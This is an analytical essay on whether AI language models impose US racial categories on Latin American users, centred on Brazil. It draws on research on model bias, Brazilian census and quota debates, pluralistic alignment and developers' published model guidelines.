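The difference for presidential votes is large and appears in all four models tested. The relative scores for abortion exaggerate the problem, because the statistical program used for comparison had access to the answers it was predicting and could partly memorise them. Its accuracy was 97% in Chile and 70% in the United States, so Llama's relative score is much lower in Chile even though Llama's actual accuracy was only nine percentage points lower there.

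The finding about race is weaker than the news reports imply. The researchers divided Americans into white and non-white, and Chileans into Indigenous and non-Indigenous. Neither division had a statistically significant effect on accuracy by itself. Predictions may have been worse for non-white American women, but that result was not statistically significant either. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that race significantly influenced accuracy in the United States.

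The two divisions also measure different things, so the study could not compare how models handle race in the two countries. The paper's main list of prompt traits does not mention race. A model could predict Chilean votes badly because it has little information about Chilean parties, regardless of how it classifies people as Indigenous.

Abeliuk and colleagues attribute the gap between the countries to training data centred on the United States. This is plausible, but they did not examine the data or compare models trained on different mixes. They also trained one version of Llama on other Chilean surveys, which raised its accuracy from 69% to 71% for presidential votes but lowered it slightly on the two other Chilean questions, so a modest amount of local data did not close the gap.

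### Knowing less about Latin America

A model that knows little about a country can make mistakes that look like American influence. In *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) tested models' knowledge of 20 Latin American countries with more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions. They based the questions on Wikipedia articles about subjects such as food, festivals and local expressions, and made a similar set about Spain.

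| Model | Spain | Spanish America | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0% | 69.2% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 88.0% | 81.5% | 80.0% |
| Mistral Large | 87.6% | 85.4% | 84.3% |

These figures are for questions in Spanish or Portuguese. Every model tested scored higher on questions about Spain than on questions about Spanish America, although both sets were in Spanish. The questions came from different articles, so the set about Spain may have been somewhat easier. The gap was much smaller for Mistral Large than for the other two models in the table, which suggests that better models can overcome much of it.

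PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, scored 82.0% on the Spanish American questions, slightly below the 83.9% scored by Mistral Medium, a general model. Building a model for the region does not guarantee that it will score higher than a general one on questions about the region.

The questions suggest another possible source of error, though they do not test racial classification. When a model answers a Mexican user in Spanish and uses a racial term in an unfamiliar way, it may be following usage in Spain. A tester who compared its answers only with American and Mexican ones could mistake this for American influence, so a Spanish-language test should also include raters from Spain.

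## Whether US categories are an imposition on Latin America

Critics who call US racial categories an imposition need more than evidence that a model uses them in Brazil or Mexico, because use alone does not prove harm. Their further argument usually has four steps.

1. Racial categories grow out of particular histories. The one-drop rule, for example, grew out of slavery and segregation in the United States.
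2. The United States has far more power than other countries to spread its categories.
3. As the categories spread, they distort how people elsewhere see themselves.
4. Language models should therefore not carry them abroad.

The best-known version of this argument is *On the Cunning of Imperialist Reason*, an essay by the French sociologists Pierre Bourdieu and Loïc Wacquant that appeared in English in 1999. Brazil was one of their main examples. They wrote that an American foundation made its aid conditional on US-style affirmative action, and that American researchers urged leaders of Brazil's Black movement to denounce the category *pardo* and mobilise everyone of African descent in opposition to whites. They argued that the worldwide export of American scholarly categories was making an American folk idea of race almost universal.

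Bourdieu and Wacquant thought the most insidious cultural exports were isolated terms that look technical, rather than grand theories, which are fairly easy to recognise. A list of races in a dataset fits that description well, and Khan and Fu give a similar warning about face datasets as cultural exports.

### Brazil's own Black politics

The one-drop rule has an American history, but that doesn't mean every division between Black and white comes from the United States. Most replies to the essay concentrated on this point.

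*Como se fosse bumerangue* (Domingues, 2013) tells the history of the Frente Negra Brasileira (Brazilian Black Front), founded by Black activists in São Paulo in September 1931. Its statutes described it as a political and social union of the nation's "Gente Negra" (Black people). It ran a school, a dental surgery and a voter registration post, and claimed more than sixty branches by 1936. Estimates of its membership range from several thousand to 200,000. Its first president rejected liberal democracy and often praised European fascist movements, so the organisation was hardly a copy of American civil rights politics.

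The *Chicago Defender*, then the leading Black newspaper in the United States, nevertheless reported that its editor, Robert Abbott, had persuaded Brazilians to organise. Domingues shows that this was false, and that the proposal came from a Brazilian, Francisco Costa Santos. Abbott had, however, toured Brazil in 1923, and the *Defender* later exchanged material with *O Clarim da Alvorada*, a Black newspaper in São Paulo. Between 1933 and 1937, the *Defender* published 29 reports on the Frente Negra.

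In the 1930s the *Defender*, a Black American newspaper, blamed the United States for exporting racism to Brazil. It told readers that white American immigrants were bringing colour prejudice to a country known for justice and equality, and that the Frente Negra was fighting back. Sixty years later, Bourdieu and Wacquant instead criticised the United States for exporting a way of opposing racism.

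Michael Hanchard, an American political scientist whose book on Brazil's Black movement was one of the essay's main targets, replied that Black politics had always crossed national borders. As Domingues summarises the reply, Black activists in Brazil and the United States belonged to one wider network. In *The missteps of anti-imperialism reason* (2002), the historian John French argued that the essay misrepresented Hanchard's book and oversimplified how ideas circulate. Beigel's *Sobre las astucias de los tabús intelectuales* (2012) considers whether the essay received little attention because it overlooked conditions within Brazil.

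These replies refute the claim that Brazilians learned to organise as Black people from American foundations in the 1990s. They are less useful for judging how much of today's vocabulary is local, because ideas can travel in both directions and still travel more in one than the other.

### How much power the foundations had

*US Foundations and Racial Reasoning in Brazil* (Telles, 2003) reports that the Ford Foundation was by far the largest funder of Brazil's Black organisations. The sociologist Edward Telles ran the foundation's human rights programme in Rio de Janeiro from 1997 to 2000, so he knew how its funding worked, but he was also defending decisions he had helped to make.

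Telles found no evidence for the charge about affirmative action. Bourdieu and Wacquant had named the Rockefeller Foundation, but the director of the programme it funded told Telles that nobody had required affirmative action. Telles suspects that Bourdieu and Wacquant were thinking of the Ford Foundation's "diversity table". Ford asked every organisation it funded in Brazil to count its staff by sex and as white or non-white, and to explain any imbalance. Telles says that funding did not depend on the answers and that he recalls no complaints.

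This was still pressure, though probably milder than the essay alleged. Telles writes that the table was meant to create sensitivity to race and gender where it did not already exist. An organisation that wants its grant renewed will notice what its funder asks about, even if no answer on the form counts against it.

Brazilian institutions could resist US influence, however. In 1977 the military government suspended another US funder, the Inter-American Foundation, over two projects on racial discrimination, and Ford began to fund research on race only in 1979. By the time Telles wrote, Brazilian government agencies paid for most research in the field, and scholars published it mainly in Portuguese.

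Activists objected too. At a meeting in Santiago to prepare for the 2001 UN conference on racism, Telles saw Black leaders from Brazil, Honduras and Uruguay rebuke the head of a major US civil rights organisation. They criticised Americans who spoke of a shared Black brotherhood but ignored Black Latin Americans or stayed silent about US policies that hurt them. The leaders accepted the category Black, but not that Americans should decide what it meant for everyone.

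Telles's defence is harder to extend to language models. A Brazilian organisation can argue with a programme officer, and half of Ford's field staff came from the regions where they worked. A chatbot user can also argue, but her objection normally changes only her own conversation. The developer decides how the model answers everyone else, so the claim about unequal power is stronger for models than it was for foundations.

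### Racial democracy

People who say that American categories distort how Brazilians see themselves assume that Brazilians saw themselves more accurately before. For much of the 20th century, the leading view in Brazil was racial democracy, the idea that centuries of racial mixture had spared the country the racism of the United States. The writer Gilberto Freyre did the most to popularise this idea after 1933. Earlier thinkers had feared that mixture would cause degeneration, but Freyre celebrated it and later described Brazilians as a new *moreno* (brown) people.

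Telles accepts that Brazil has much less residential segregation and more intermarriage than the United States. About 20% of white Brazilians had a non-white spouse, compared with less than 1% of white Americans, although Brazil's larger non-white population explains most of the difference.

Telles denies that any of this makes Brazil less racist. He points out that men and women live in the same households, and nobody takes that as proof that sexism does not exist. He also accuses Bourdieu and Wacquant of using an American test themselves, because they treated low segregation as a sign of less racism. Wacquant has since proposed that sociologists study categorisation, segregation, discrimination, ghettoisation and violence as separate forms of racial domination, which would mean that a country could have little of one and a lot of another.

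The evidence against racial democracy is strong. Telles reports that from 1960 onwards, Black and brown men in Brazil earned 40% to 60% of what white men earned, while Black men in the United States earned 60% to 75% in 1960 and 1982. Brazilian elites also subsidised European immigration and discouraged other immigration because they saw the large non-white population as an obstacle to development.

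The Brazilian writer Bruna Frascolla defends much of the older view in the American magazine Compact. She argues that darker Brazilians are poorer largely because so many live in the Northeast, which declined along with its sugar industry while European immigrants settled in the South and Southeast. Region probably explains part of the disparity, but it can hardly explain the pay gap that Sant'Anna and colleagues found between similar workers at the same firm.

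The idea of racial democracy also had ties to the United States. Freyre had studied at Columbia University in New York under the anthropologist Franz Boas, and the *Chicago Defender* repeated the idea to Black American readers. Someone who rejects American categories as foreign and prefers racial democracy as the local view overestimates how separate the two countries' histories are.

American culture has probably changed how some Brazilians describe themselves. *Multiracial versus collective black categories* (Bailey and Telles, 2006) reports that the share of Brazilians who called themselves *negro* without prompting rose from 0.5% in 1976 to 2.9% in 1995, and it links the word's appeal to young people partly to American music, film and television. But a young Brazilian who hears the word in a song and decides that it describes her life has not necessarily misunderstood herself. Calling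 the change a distortion would require evidence that she would reject the word if she knew more, and the surveys provide none.

### Moreno, parda or negra

Telling a model to use local categories does not settle which ones to use. Before the 2000 census, Brazilians debated two changes to the official list. One would have added *moreno*, an everyday word for brown or dark that can describe almost anyone. The other would have combined *preto* and *pardo* into a single category, *negro*.

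Bailey and Telles tested both ideas with a 1995 survey of about 5,000 adults in Brazilian cities. Interviewers first asked people their colour without offering options, then asked them to choose a census category. The next table shows what people in the three largest census categories had first called themselves.

| Open answer | Chose branca | Chose parda | Chose preta |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | 73.5% | 3.5% | 0.3% |
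| moreno | 13.3% | 60.6% | 37.9% |
| moreno claro (light moreno) | 7.7% | 7.1% | 2.5% |
| pardo | 0.4% | 18.8% | 2.4% |
| preto | 0.1% | 2.1% | 29.7% |
| negro | 0.0% | 1.7% | 18.0% |
| other | 4.9% | 6.2% | 9.1% |

Supporters of *moreno*, led by the American anthropologist Marvin Harris, argued that people have a civil right to classify themselves in their own terms. The table supports this argument, since three times as many people in the census category *pardo* called themselves *moreno* as called themselves *pardo*. *Moreno* was also most popular among people with little schooling, so rejecting it meant overruling poorer Brazilians in particular.

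Telles had opposed the change because *moreno* also appeals to many people whom others treat as white. If 21% of self-declared white people moved into a *moreno* or *moreno claro* category, comparing that category's average income with that of the remaining white people would no longer show how far behind non-white Brazilians are.

The case for *negro* as a single category for pretos and pardos starts from inequality. Studies found that both groups were similarly far behind white people, so the main division in Brazilian society seemed to be between white and non-white people. Black activists argued that separate names for shades of brown hid this division and discouraged people from organising against it. In 1996 the federal government, through its human rights programme, told IBGE to adopt the category. IBGE kept the old list, largely because people understood it better in tests.

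Bailey and Telles warn that the change, which was intended to reveal inequality, could have backfired because hardly any pardos called themselves *negro*. If the 2022 census had offered only white and *negro*, and pardos had split evenly between them, the white share would have risen from 43.5% to about 66%, and only a third of Brazilians would have been counted as *negro*.

Everyday usage of *negro* has remained narrower than the legal category. In 1995, 82% of the people who volunteered *negro* chose *preta* from the census list and 18% chose *parda*. IBGE's 2016 pilot in two cities in Rio de Janeiro state found almost the same split, although *negro* was a much more common answer there.

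Researchers have mostly avoided the problem by letting people choose *preta* or *parda* and then combining the two groups as *negra*, so the total includes people who don't call themselves *negra*. A model can use the category the same way when it discusses Brazilian inequality, without implying anything about how a particular person sees herself.

Critics object even to the combined total. Frascolla calls it a revival of the one-drop rule and says its supporters treat pardos as Black people who are ashamed to admit it. She also points out that many pardos descend from Indigenous people. This objection is stronger, because the statistics count a parda woman in the Amazon as *negra* (Black in English) even if she has no known African ancestor.

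The comparison with the one-drop rule is weaker. The Brazilian total depends on the colour people declare, so it excludes a woman who calls herself white even if her grandmother was Black. Both systems remove the middle category from the final count, which people can reasonably object to, but they use different rules to do it.

### Quotas and the panels that check appearance

Racial categories matter more when they decide who gets a university place. Bailey and Telles describe how the State University of Rio de Janeiro opened its quota to *pardos* and *negros* in 2001, then restricted it to *negros* in 2003 after complaints that white applicants were declaring themselves *pardo*. Administrators reasoned that white students might claim to be mixed but were unlikely to claim to be *negro*. In 2004 the University of Brasília required applicants to be *preta* or *parda* in colour and to declare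 themselves *negro*.

As of 2026, two federal laws set the main rules for racial quotas in Brazil. The 2012 Quota Law, revised in 2023, requires federal universities to reserve at least half of their places for students from public schools. Some of those places are set aside for preta, parda and Indigenous students, and for members of *quilombos* (communities that trace their origins to people who escaped slavery), in proportion to these groups' share of the state's population. A 2025 law raised the reserved share of federal jobs from 20% to 30%.

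In 2017 Brazil's Supreme Court accepted panels that check the race applicants for federal jobs declare. The panels judge appearance and ignore ancestry, so a photograph of a Black grandmother does not help a candidate who looks white. This standard is close to the opposite of the US one-drop rule, and it has a clear rationale, since people who discriminate usually go by appearance.

This system counts light-skinned pardos when it sets quotas, though a panel would reject some of them if they applied for a reserved place. In a state where 60% of people are preta or parda, a university with 1,000 places would reserve about 300 for them. That 60% includes everyone recorded as pardo in the census.

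Frascolla uses individual cases to argue that the panels are arbitrary. In 2007, one panel ruled that one identical twin was white and the other Black. In 2024, the University of São Paulo rejected a young man whom she considers obviously brown. Cases chosen by an opponent can't show how often panels go wrong, but some inconsistency is inevitable. If each member of a five-person panel independently had a 70% chance of seeing a particular candidate as parda, a majority would accept the candidate 84% of the time, and two such panels would reach different decisions about 27% of the time. Brazilian employers similarly disagreed about the race of the same workers.

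Telles reports a 2000 survey in the state of Rio de Janeiro in which 55% supported university quotas for Black people, so it is hard to describe the quotas as something Americans forced on an unwilling public. Among those who had not finished primary school, 78% of white people and 84% of non-white people were in favour. Resistance was strongest among white university graduates, only 4% of whom were in favour, compared with 36% of non-white graduates. The survey is old and covers only one state.

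### What Brazilian critics say about AI

Brazilian critics of AI in 2026 often have a different complaint from Bourdieu and Wacquant's. In Folha de S.Paulo's *Racismo algorítmico é falha estrutural, não técnica, afirmam pesquisadoras* (2026), Instituto da Hora and Desvelar, two Brazilian organisations that study race and technology, argue that racist results come from the way companies build technology and are not isolated errors. The article also reports a proposal to call the problem "computational epistemicide" (epistemicide is the destruction of a people's knowledge).

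In one of the article's examples, a news site used a tool from the design company Canva in 2024 to extend a photograph of Lélia Gonzalez, a Black Brazilian feminist scholar, beyond its edges. The tool added lines of cocaine to the table in front of her. The employee who made the image tried the tool on pictures of white people and did not get the same result. Canva told the newspaper that it could no longer reconstruct what had happened and had since replaced the model. This informal comparison can't establish how often the tool made such additions, but better Brazilian census categories would not have prevented this one.

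Guido Melo, a writer from Salvador, warns in *My mother's buried story* (Africa Is a Country, 2026) that AI tools trained on Eurocentric data could erase Afro-Brazilian history on an industrial scale. Melo's mother grew up in a rural settlement in Bahia, where her family used the licuri palm for oil, flour, milk and crafts. He writes that a reader can find facts about the palm online, but not its place in her life. A model cannot learn a history that nobody wrote down, so rebalancing the existing data would not be enough.

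Franco (2026), in *Que Brasil a IA conhece?*, writes about Indigenous people and also describes AI tools' mistakes as erasure. This concern overlaps with Alana's finding that chatbots made the most errors on questions about Indigenous musicians.

These critics would gain little from a model that stopped using American categories. Melo calls himself Black, although one of his grandfathers was a blue-eyed man of Portuguese descent and his grandmother was both Indigenous and African. If a model corrected him to *pardo* to respect Brazilian categories, it would override his self-description, just as an American rule might override someone else's. Making a model avoid the word *negra* could also make Black Brazilians harder to find in its answers, which is the problem these critics want to solve.

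### When a model tells a parda user that she is Black

Suppose Marina, the teacher from Belém, tells a chatbot in Portuguese that she is parda, and it replies, "Você é negra" (You are Black). Whether the reply is an imposition depends on what she asked and what reason the model gives.

If she asked how official statistics on racial inequality would count her, *negra* would be the correct answer. This collective category has Brazilian origins and Brazilian supporters, so the reply would not show that the model had learned anything from the United States.

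If the model labels Marina Black because her grandmother was, it applies a rule that neither the census nor the quota panels follow. This reply best fits the imposition argument because the ancestry rule has a history in the United States, a few American companies provide the model to millions of Brazilians, and the reply contradicts what Marina has just said about herself.

The model might also reply that Marina is really Black and has not yet accepted it. Some Brazilian activists hold a similar view, so the claim does not necessarily come from the US. But the model would still be presenting one side of a Brazilian dispute as a fact about Marina. If she had described herself as *negra*, the reply "You are parda, not negra" would present the other side as fact.

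The argument should therefore object to imposing categories on people, not to models carrying American categories abroad. A model needs those categories to explain American history or help a Brazilian in Boston with a hospital form. But it should not apply them to people who have given no sign of wanting them, or apply Brazilian categories to people who reject them.

The reason a model gives can also matter in practice. If Marina believed that her grandmother's race made her eligible, she might apply for a reserved federal job without realising that a panel would judge only her appearance.

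## What a model serving many countries should do

Even a model that imposes racial categories on nobody has to use some, because people ask it to fill in forms, translate documents and describe photographs. It also serves many countries at once, so its developer can't just adopt one country's list. Research on pluralistic alignment, or designing models to serve people whose values and concepts differ, deals with this kind of problem. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of such alignment.

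- Under Overton pluralism, the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- Under steerable pluralism, the model answers from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a culture or a school of thought.
- Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population gives it.

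### One photograph and three kinds of answer

Suppose a user in Brazil uploads a photograph of Marina, the parda teacher from Belém, and asks, "Qual é a raça desta pessoa?" (What race is this person?). Suppose also that of 100 Brazilians who saw the same photograph, 60 called her parda, 25 branca, 12 preta and 3 indígena.

An Overton-pluralistic model would reply that most Brazilians would probably say parda and some would say branca or preta. Sorensen and colleagues suggest deciding which answers are reasonable by polling people and setting a minimum level of support. All three answers qualify if the minimum is 10%, but only parda does if it is 30%. If the poll included Americans, "Latina" might qualify as well. The choice of whom to poll and what minimum to set therefore determines much of the answer in advance.

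A tester can score such replies against the list. If the model answers parda, branca and latina, two of its three answers are reasonable (a precision of 67%), and it has given two of the three reasonable answers (a recall of 67%).

Listing several views fails when people mostly agree. If 97 of 100 raters call a man preta, adding two alternatives creates false balance. Sorensen and colleagues treat an answer that nearly everyone accepts as simply correct. They suggest stating how much support each alternative has, though they note that models were poor at this in 2024. Listing several views also fails on a form with room for only one answer. Training a model to list them has become easier. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to do it, whereas an earlier method needed a set of community-specific models and another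 model to merge their answers.

A steerable model needs the user to name a perspective, for instance "pelas categorias do IBGE" (using IBGE's categories), and must then apply it faithfully. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a changed answer does not show that the model has done so. Suppose a model calls 100 people Black when the user names no country, and calls all of them parda when the user mentions Brazil. If Brazilian raters would call 60 of them parda, 30 preta and 10 branca, the model has changed every answer but got only 60 right.

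The perspective a model adopts can also be too broad. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined groups hide differences among the people in them. "Brazilian" is a good example, since employers in the South and the North classify similar-looking workers very differently. IBGE's system raises a more basic problem because it relies on what people declare, so a model applying it faithfully to a stranger's photograph would have to answer that someone needs to ask the person.

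For distributional pluralism, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives the condition

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here x is the question, y an answer and g the population. The model's probability of giving each answer (P_M) should be close to the share of people who give it (P_H). For Marina's photograph, the model would answer parda 60% of the time and branca 25%. Two users who sent the same picture would then get different answers about 56% of the time, which would not help either of them. The model would also copy the raters' prejudices, including any tendency to see educated people as whiter.

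For a single photograph, giving the range of answers seems best, as long as the model presents it as how others might see Marina and not as her race.

### Which signal to follow

Users rarely say whose categories they want, so a model has to work it out from other signals.

| Signal | What it can settle | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the prompt | Which countries are likely | Many countries share Spanish, and migrants keep their language |
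| Country | Which official list and laws usually apply | The user may be abroad or asking about somewhere else |
| The user's own words | How she describes herself | An everyday term such as *morena* may not be on the list |
| The institution's form | The exact list of answers | Her answer on it may not be how she describes herself elsewhere |

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) discusses the same difficulty in law, where a model has to assume a jurisdiction when someone asks whether a contract is enforceable without saying where. The paper describes unstated US assumptions as a by-product of how developers train and test models. It suggests instead inferring the jurisdiction from the user's location, the conversation so far and the language of the question, or, best of all, asking the user.

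The comparison with contracts is limited because a person's own answer partly determines her racial category, while a contract falls under some country's law whatever the parties call it. Her location can therefore suggest which list of categories to use, but not which category on that list applies to her.

If there is a form, the model should use the form's racial categories and choose among them based on the user's words. Without a form, it should use the categories of the country the question is about. The language of the prompt is useful mainly for guessing that country when nothing else indicates it.

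Asking is worthwhile when

chance of a wrong answer × cost of the mistake > cost of the question

If ticking the wrong race box on a form would delay a patient ten minutes at a reception desk, and answering a question would take her ten seconds, the model should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above about 1.7%. But asking also brings race into the conversation. A model writing a recommendation letter for a student in Mexico doesn't need to know the student's race, so it shouldn't ask.

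### How well models respond to these signals

Experiments on topics other than race support giving the language of a question the lowest priority. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models often give American answers when a question in a language other than English doesn't name a country. Veselovsky and colleagues found that, for most models, naming the country in an English question helped more than asking in the local language.

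Portuguese is useful for studying defaults and control because Brazil and Portugal use different words and grammar. For *P3B3*, two language experts wrote 74 conversations, with 203 user messages, that contain no clue to the user's variety of Portuguese. One begins with a user asking about other transport while their car is being repaired. The word for "bus" in the answer would be *ônibus* in Brazilian Portuguese and *autocarro* in European Portuguese.

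The researchers ran each conversation three times, once with no instructions, once with an opening request for Brazilian Portuguese, and once with an opening request for European Portuguese. Gemini 3 Flash then rated the answers on a scale from fully Brazilian (0 in the next table) to fully European (100).

| Model | No instruction | Asked for Brazilian | Asked for European |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.6 | 10.6 | 47.7 |
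| Qwen3 8B | 10.4 | 7.9 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.5 | 11.9 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.2 | 7.3 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7 | 4.1 | 99.8 |

Most models default to Brazilian Portuguese, probably because Brazilians write most of the Portuguese text in large training sets. Larger and newer models default to it less strongly and follow instructions much better. Gemini's ratings of 200 answers agreed with two linguists' ratings at least as well as the linguists agreed with each other. Gemini also rated its own answers, which is a reason for caution, but its answers scored 99.3 on a separate classifier when it was asked for European Portuguese.

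Two of the failures in *P3B3* would also matter if they occurred with racial categories. Weaker models drifted back towards Brazilian Portuguese over the first three turns, so one instruction at the start was not enough. They also mixed Brazilian grammar with some European vocabulary. A model could similarly say "parda" while applying an American ancestry rule. *P3B3* measures only language, so a model that uses Brazilian words such as *ônibus* may still classify people by American racial categories.

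### Four cases

Suppose a clinic in Belém uses a chatbot to complete its patient form, which lists the five census categories. A patient, Marina, has typed "sou morena" (I'm *morena*). The model has to use the form's categories, but *morena* isn't one of them, and people who use the word are spread across all five. The model should list the options and let her choose. If she isn't there to answer, it should leave the field blank.

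Guessing from her photograph would annoy her and distort the clinic's statistics. A model that classified people the way Brazilian employers do would move 43 of every 100 parda patients into the white group, making any health difference between the groups harder to detect. If the clinic wants to know how its staff perceive patients' race, it can record that in a separate field.

Translation is a different task because it has to preserve what the original says. If a Brazilian report classifies 45.3% of the population as *parda* and 10.2% as *preta*, translating both words as "Black" would tell English readers that 55.5% of Brazilians are Black. That total is correct for the collective category *negra*, but the report counts the two groups separately. For *parda*, "mixed-race" is closer, though it implies a known mixture, and "brown" may suggest South Asian to a British reader. The safest translation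 keeps *parda* and explains it once, as "a Brazilian census category usually rendered as brown or mixed".

A footnote may not suit a novel, where it could interrupt a love scene. The model could instead translate *parda* as "brown-skinned" and explain to the user what that loses. Translating the English back into Portuguese is a useful check. If *parda* comes back as *negra* or *latina*, the first translation changed the category.

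The third case is a researcher who asks a model to simulate 1,000 Mexican survey respondents, including their race. Distributional pluralism is the right aim because the researcher wants answers that vary as the population's do. A model that answers "Hispanic" 1,000 times is using a US category that doesn't distinguish among Mexicans. Mexico's census doesn't count people as white or mestizo, so the researcher needs a survey that offers both answers.

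A model should match the answers within each group as well as the totals. Suppose half of the real respondents have lighter skin and half have darker skin, and 80% of the lighter-skinned group and 40% of the darker-skinned group call themselves mestizo. The overall share is 60%. A model that gave 60% for both groups would match the total but miss the difference between them.

The survey results a model is meant to match are also uncertain. With 1,000 respondents, a measured share of 60% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. For a minority with 50 respondents in the same survey, the margin is about 14 points, so researchers can barely check a simulation of the groups they know least about. Sorensen and colleagues also report initial evidence that standard post-training makes models match populations less well. Models predicted Chileans' votes less accurately than Americans'.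 Simulated respondents should not replace real Mexicans in research on small minorities.

In the last case, Marina has moved to Boston and asks in Portuguese which race to mark on a hospital form. The model should use the form's categories, whatever language she writes in. The form may have separate questions on race and Hispanic origin or the newer combined question, so the model should first ask which it has. It can then explain that American definitions are based mainly on origins. Her Black grandmother may be a reason to mark Black, and her Indigenous grandfather a reason to mark American Indian, though she doesn't have to mark either. She can mark more than one if the form allows it.

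Marina might also ask how Americans will see her, which is a question about ascribed race. Some may take her for Latina and others for Black, depending partly on whether they hear her speak. The model should let her choose which box to tick, and it should not start calling her Black in later conversations just because she once ticked "Black" on a form.

### What developers' published rules imply

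In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it intends its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The new guidance on context is the part most relevant to race. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German trade publication KIberblick, models should distinguish what a user said from what the models themselves inferred, state an assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, and avoid treating a one-off request as a lasting preference.

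In Marina's case, "sou parda" is her own statement, while anything the model concludes from her photograph or her Portuguese is an inference. The Spec also tells models to respect the setting in which a user shared something. In its example, a woman has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. By the same reasoning, the model should not repeat Marina's answer from a clinic's form in an email to her employer.

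*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning against "a model that privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The warning is about people's wishes, but it applies at least as well to a model that tells a parda user she is really Black.

Other parts of the Spec are harder to apply. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists following relevant social norms among the Spec's aims. In a country whose national story discourages talk of race, a model could take this as a reason to avoid a question about discrimination. The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), argued that refusing to discuss a polarising topic implicitly endorses the status quo.

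In another example in the 2025 version, a user asks for scores by ethnicity on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and the approved answer gives averages for American racial categories such as Asian and white. Those categories suit an American test, but an answer about Brazil's national exam should use *branca*, *parda* and the other Brazilian census categories. A model that had learned only the example's wording might use the wrong categories.

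A default list of races would fit among the "guidelines" in OpenAI's system of authority levels. Guidelines are the weakest instructions in the 2025 version, and clues in the conversation can override them without an explicit request, so the mention of a Brazilian form should be enough to replace the default list. In OpenAI's own products, however, localisation cannot override stronger principles except to comply with the law. This commitment is part of OpenAI's red-line principles, which Mowshowitz says the 2026 revision left unchanged.

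Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes Anthropic's current constitution for its Claude models as favouring broad values, with reasons for each, over rigid rules. The constitution leaves more specific guidelines open because Anthropic expects them to change. This approach suits racial categories, which vary from one form to the next. It also makes mistakes harder to challenge, because if the model calls a user Latina unprompted, she cannot point to a rule it broke.

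Principles this general do not settle which list of racial categories a model should use when a question in Portuguese names no country. A developer could settle this by publishing two or three sentences and a difficult example. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and so are little help with hard cases. A better example would be a user who says "morena" when the form offers only *parda*, *preta* and *branca*. Publishing the default would also let Brazilians object to it. This fits the aim in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) of enabling more people to understand AI and help shape it.

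Written rules are no guarantee of behaviour, and OpenAI itself says that its production models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

### Models built in the region

Another option is to use a model built for the region, such as Brazil's Sabiá or the Chilean-led Latam-GPT. The effect may depend on when in training local text is added. *P3B3* includes a useful comparison from Portugal.

| Model | No instruction | Asked for Brazilian | Asked for European |
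|---|---|---|---|
| AMALIA 9B, pretrained and fine-tuned for Portugal | 91.2 | 34.8 | 95.9 |
| Gervásio 8B, a Llama model fine-tuned for Portugal | 12.7 | 11.1 | 46.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.6 | 10.6 | 47.7 |
| Sabiá-4, specialised in Brazilian Portuguese | 8.1 | 4.6 | 87.2 |

After fine-tuning (further training on a smaller body of text), the smaller Gervásio had almost exactly the same defaults as an ordinary Llama model of the same size. AMALIA, whose pretraining also focused on European Portuguese, has a strong European default. The models differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that fine-tuning an American model on some Brazilian text is unlikely to change its defaults much.

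AMALIA also shows a possible drawback. When asked for Brazilian Portuguese, it still scored 34.8, much further from the target than most general models. Sabiá-4 did not have this difficulty with European Portuguese. Similarly, a Brazilian model that could not switch to American racial categories would be of little use to Marina in Boston.

None of these scores concerns race, and the known results for regional models on related tasks are not very encouraging. An earlier Sabiá model stereotyped Black and white women much as American models did, and Chile's PatagonIA did no better than a general model on regional questions. *Advancing Equitable AI* (Mora-Reyes, Drewyor and Reyes-Angulo, 2025) reports a better result. After fine-tuning on 54 questions about Latin America with answers from people in the region, the small model Mistral 7B improved its score for "cultural expressiveness" from 0.49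 to 0.70. But the component scores reported for the fine-tuned model give only about 0.4 under the paper's own formula, so the improvement is hard to trust.

Researchers could easily check whether Sabiá classifies people differently from a general model by running the test with American and Brazilian panels on both. Ideally, Sabiá would use Brazilian labels by default and American ones on request.

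Sorensen and colleagues recommend scoring such aims separately. They count one model as a clear improvement on another only if it is better on at least one aim and worse on none. By that standard, the larger Gervásio is not a clear improvement on a Llama model of the same size. It did better when asked for European Portuguese (75.2 against 67.8) but slightly worse when asked for Brazilian (10.8 against 6.7, where lower is better).

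A model for the whole region would still have to choose between lists of racial categories, because they differ so much from one national census to the next. A developer in Santiago may understand these differences better than one in San Francisco, but would still have to make that choice.

### Objections to local answers

A model that adapts to a country can end up stereotyping its people. Veselovsky and colleagues found that naming the country made models' stories more stereotyped. Mora-Reyes and colleagues found something similar in a small comparison of six models' answers on Latin American topics with answers from 12 people in the region. ChatGPT used words from their list of Latin American keywords nearly five times as often as one set of human answers and 14 times as often as the other, although its answers were shorter. Its typical answer was cheerful, while the typical human answer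 was strongly negative.

The best approach is for a model to adapt to a country only as much as the task requires. A Brazilian form requires Brazilian categories, but the model need not mention samba or assume anything about Marina's family. This approach works less well for fiction, because a request for a story about a parda family from Belém leaves the model to supply the local detail. In that case, the model would do better to use specific facts about Belém than a general idea of Brazilians.

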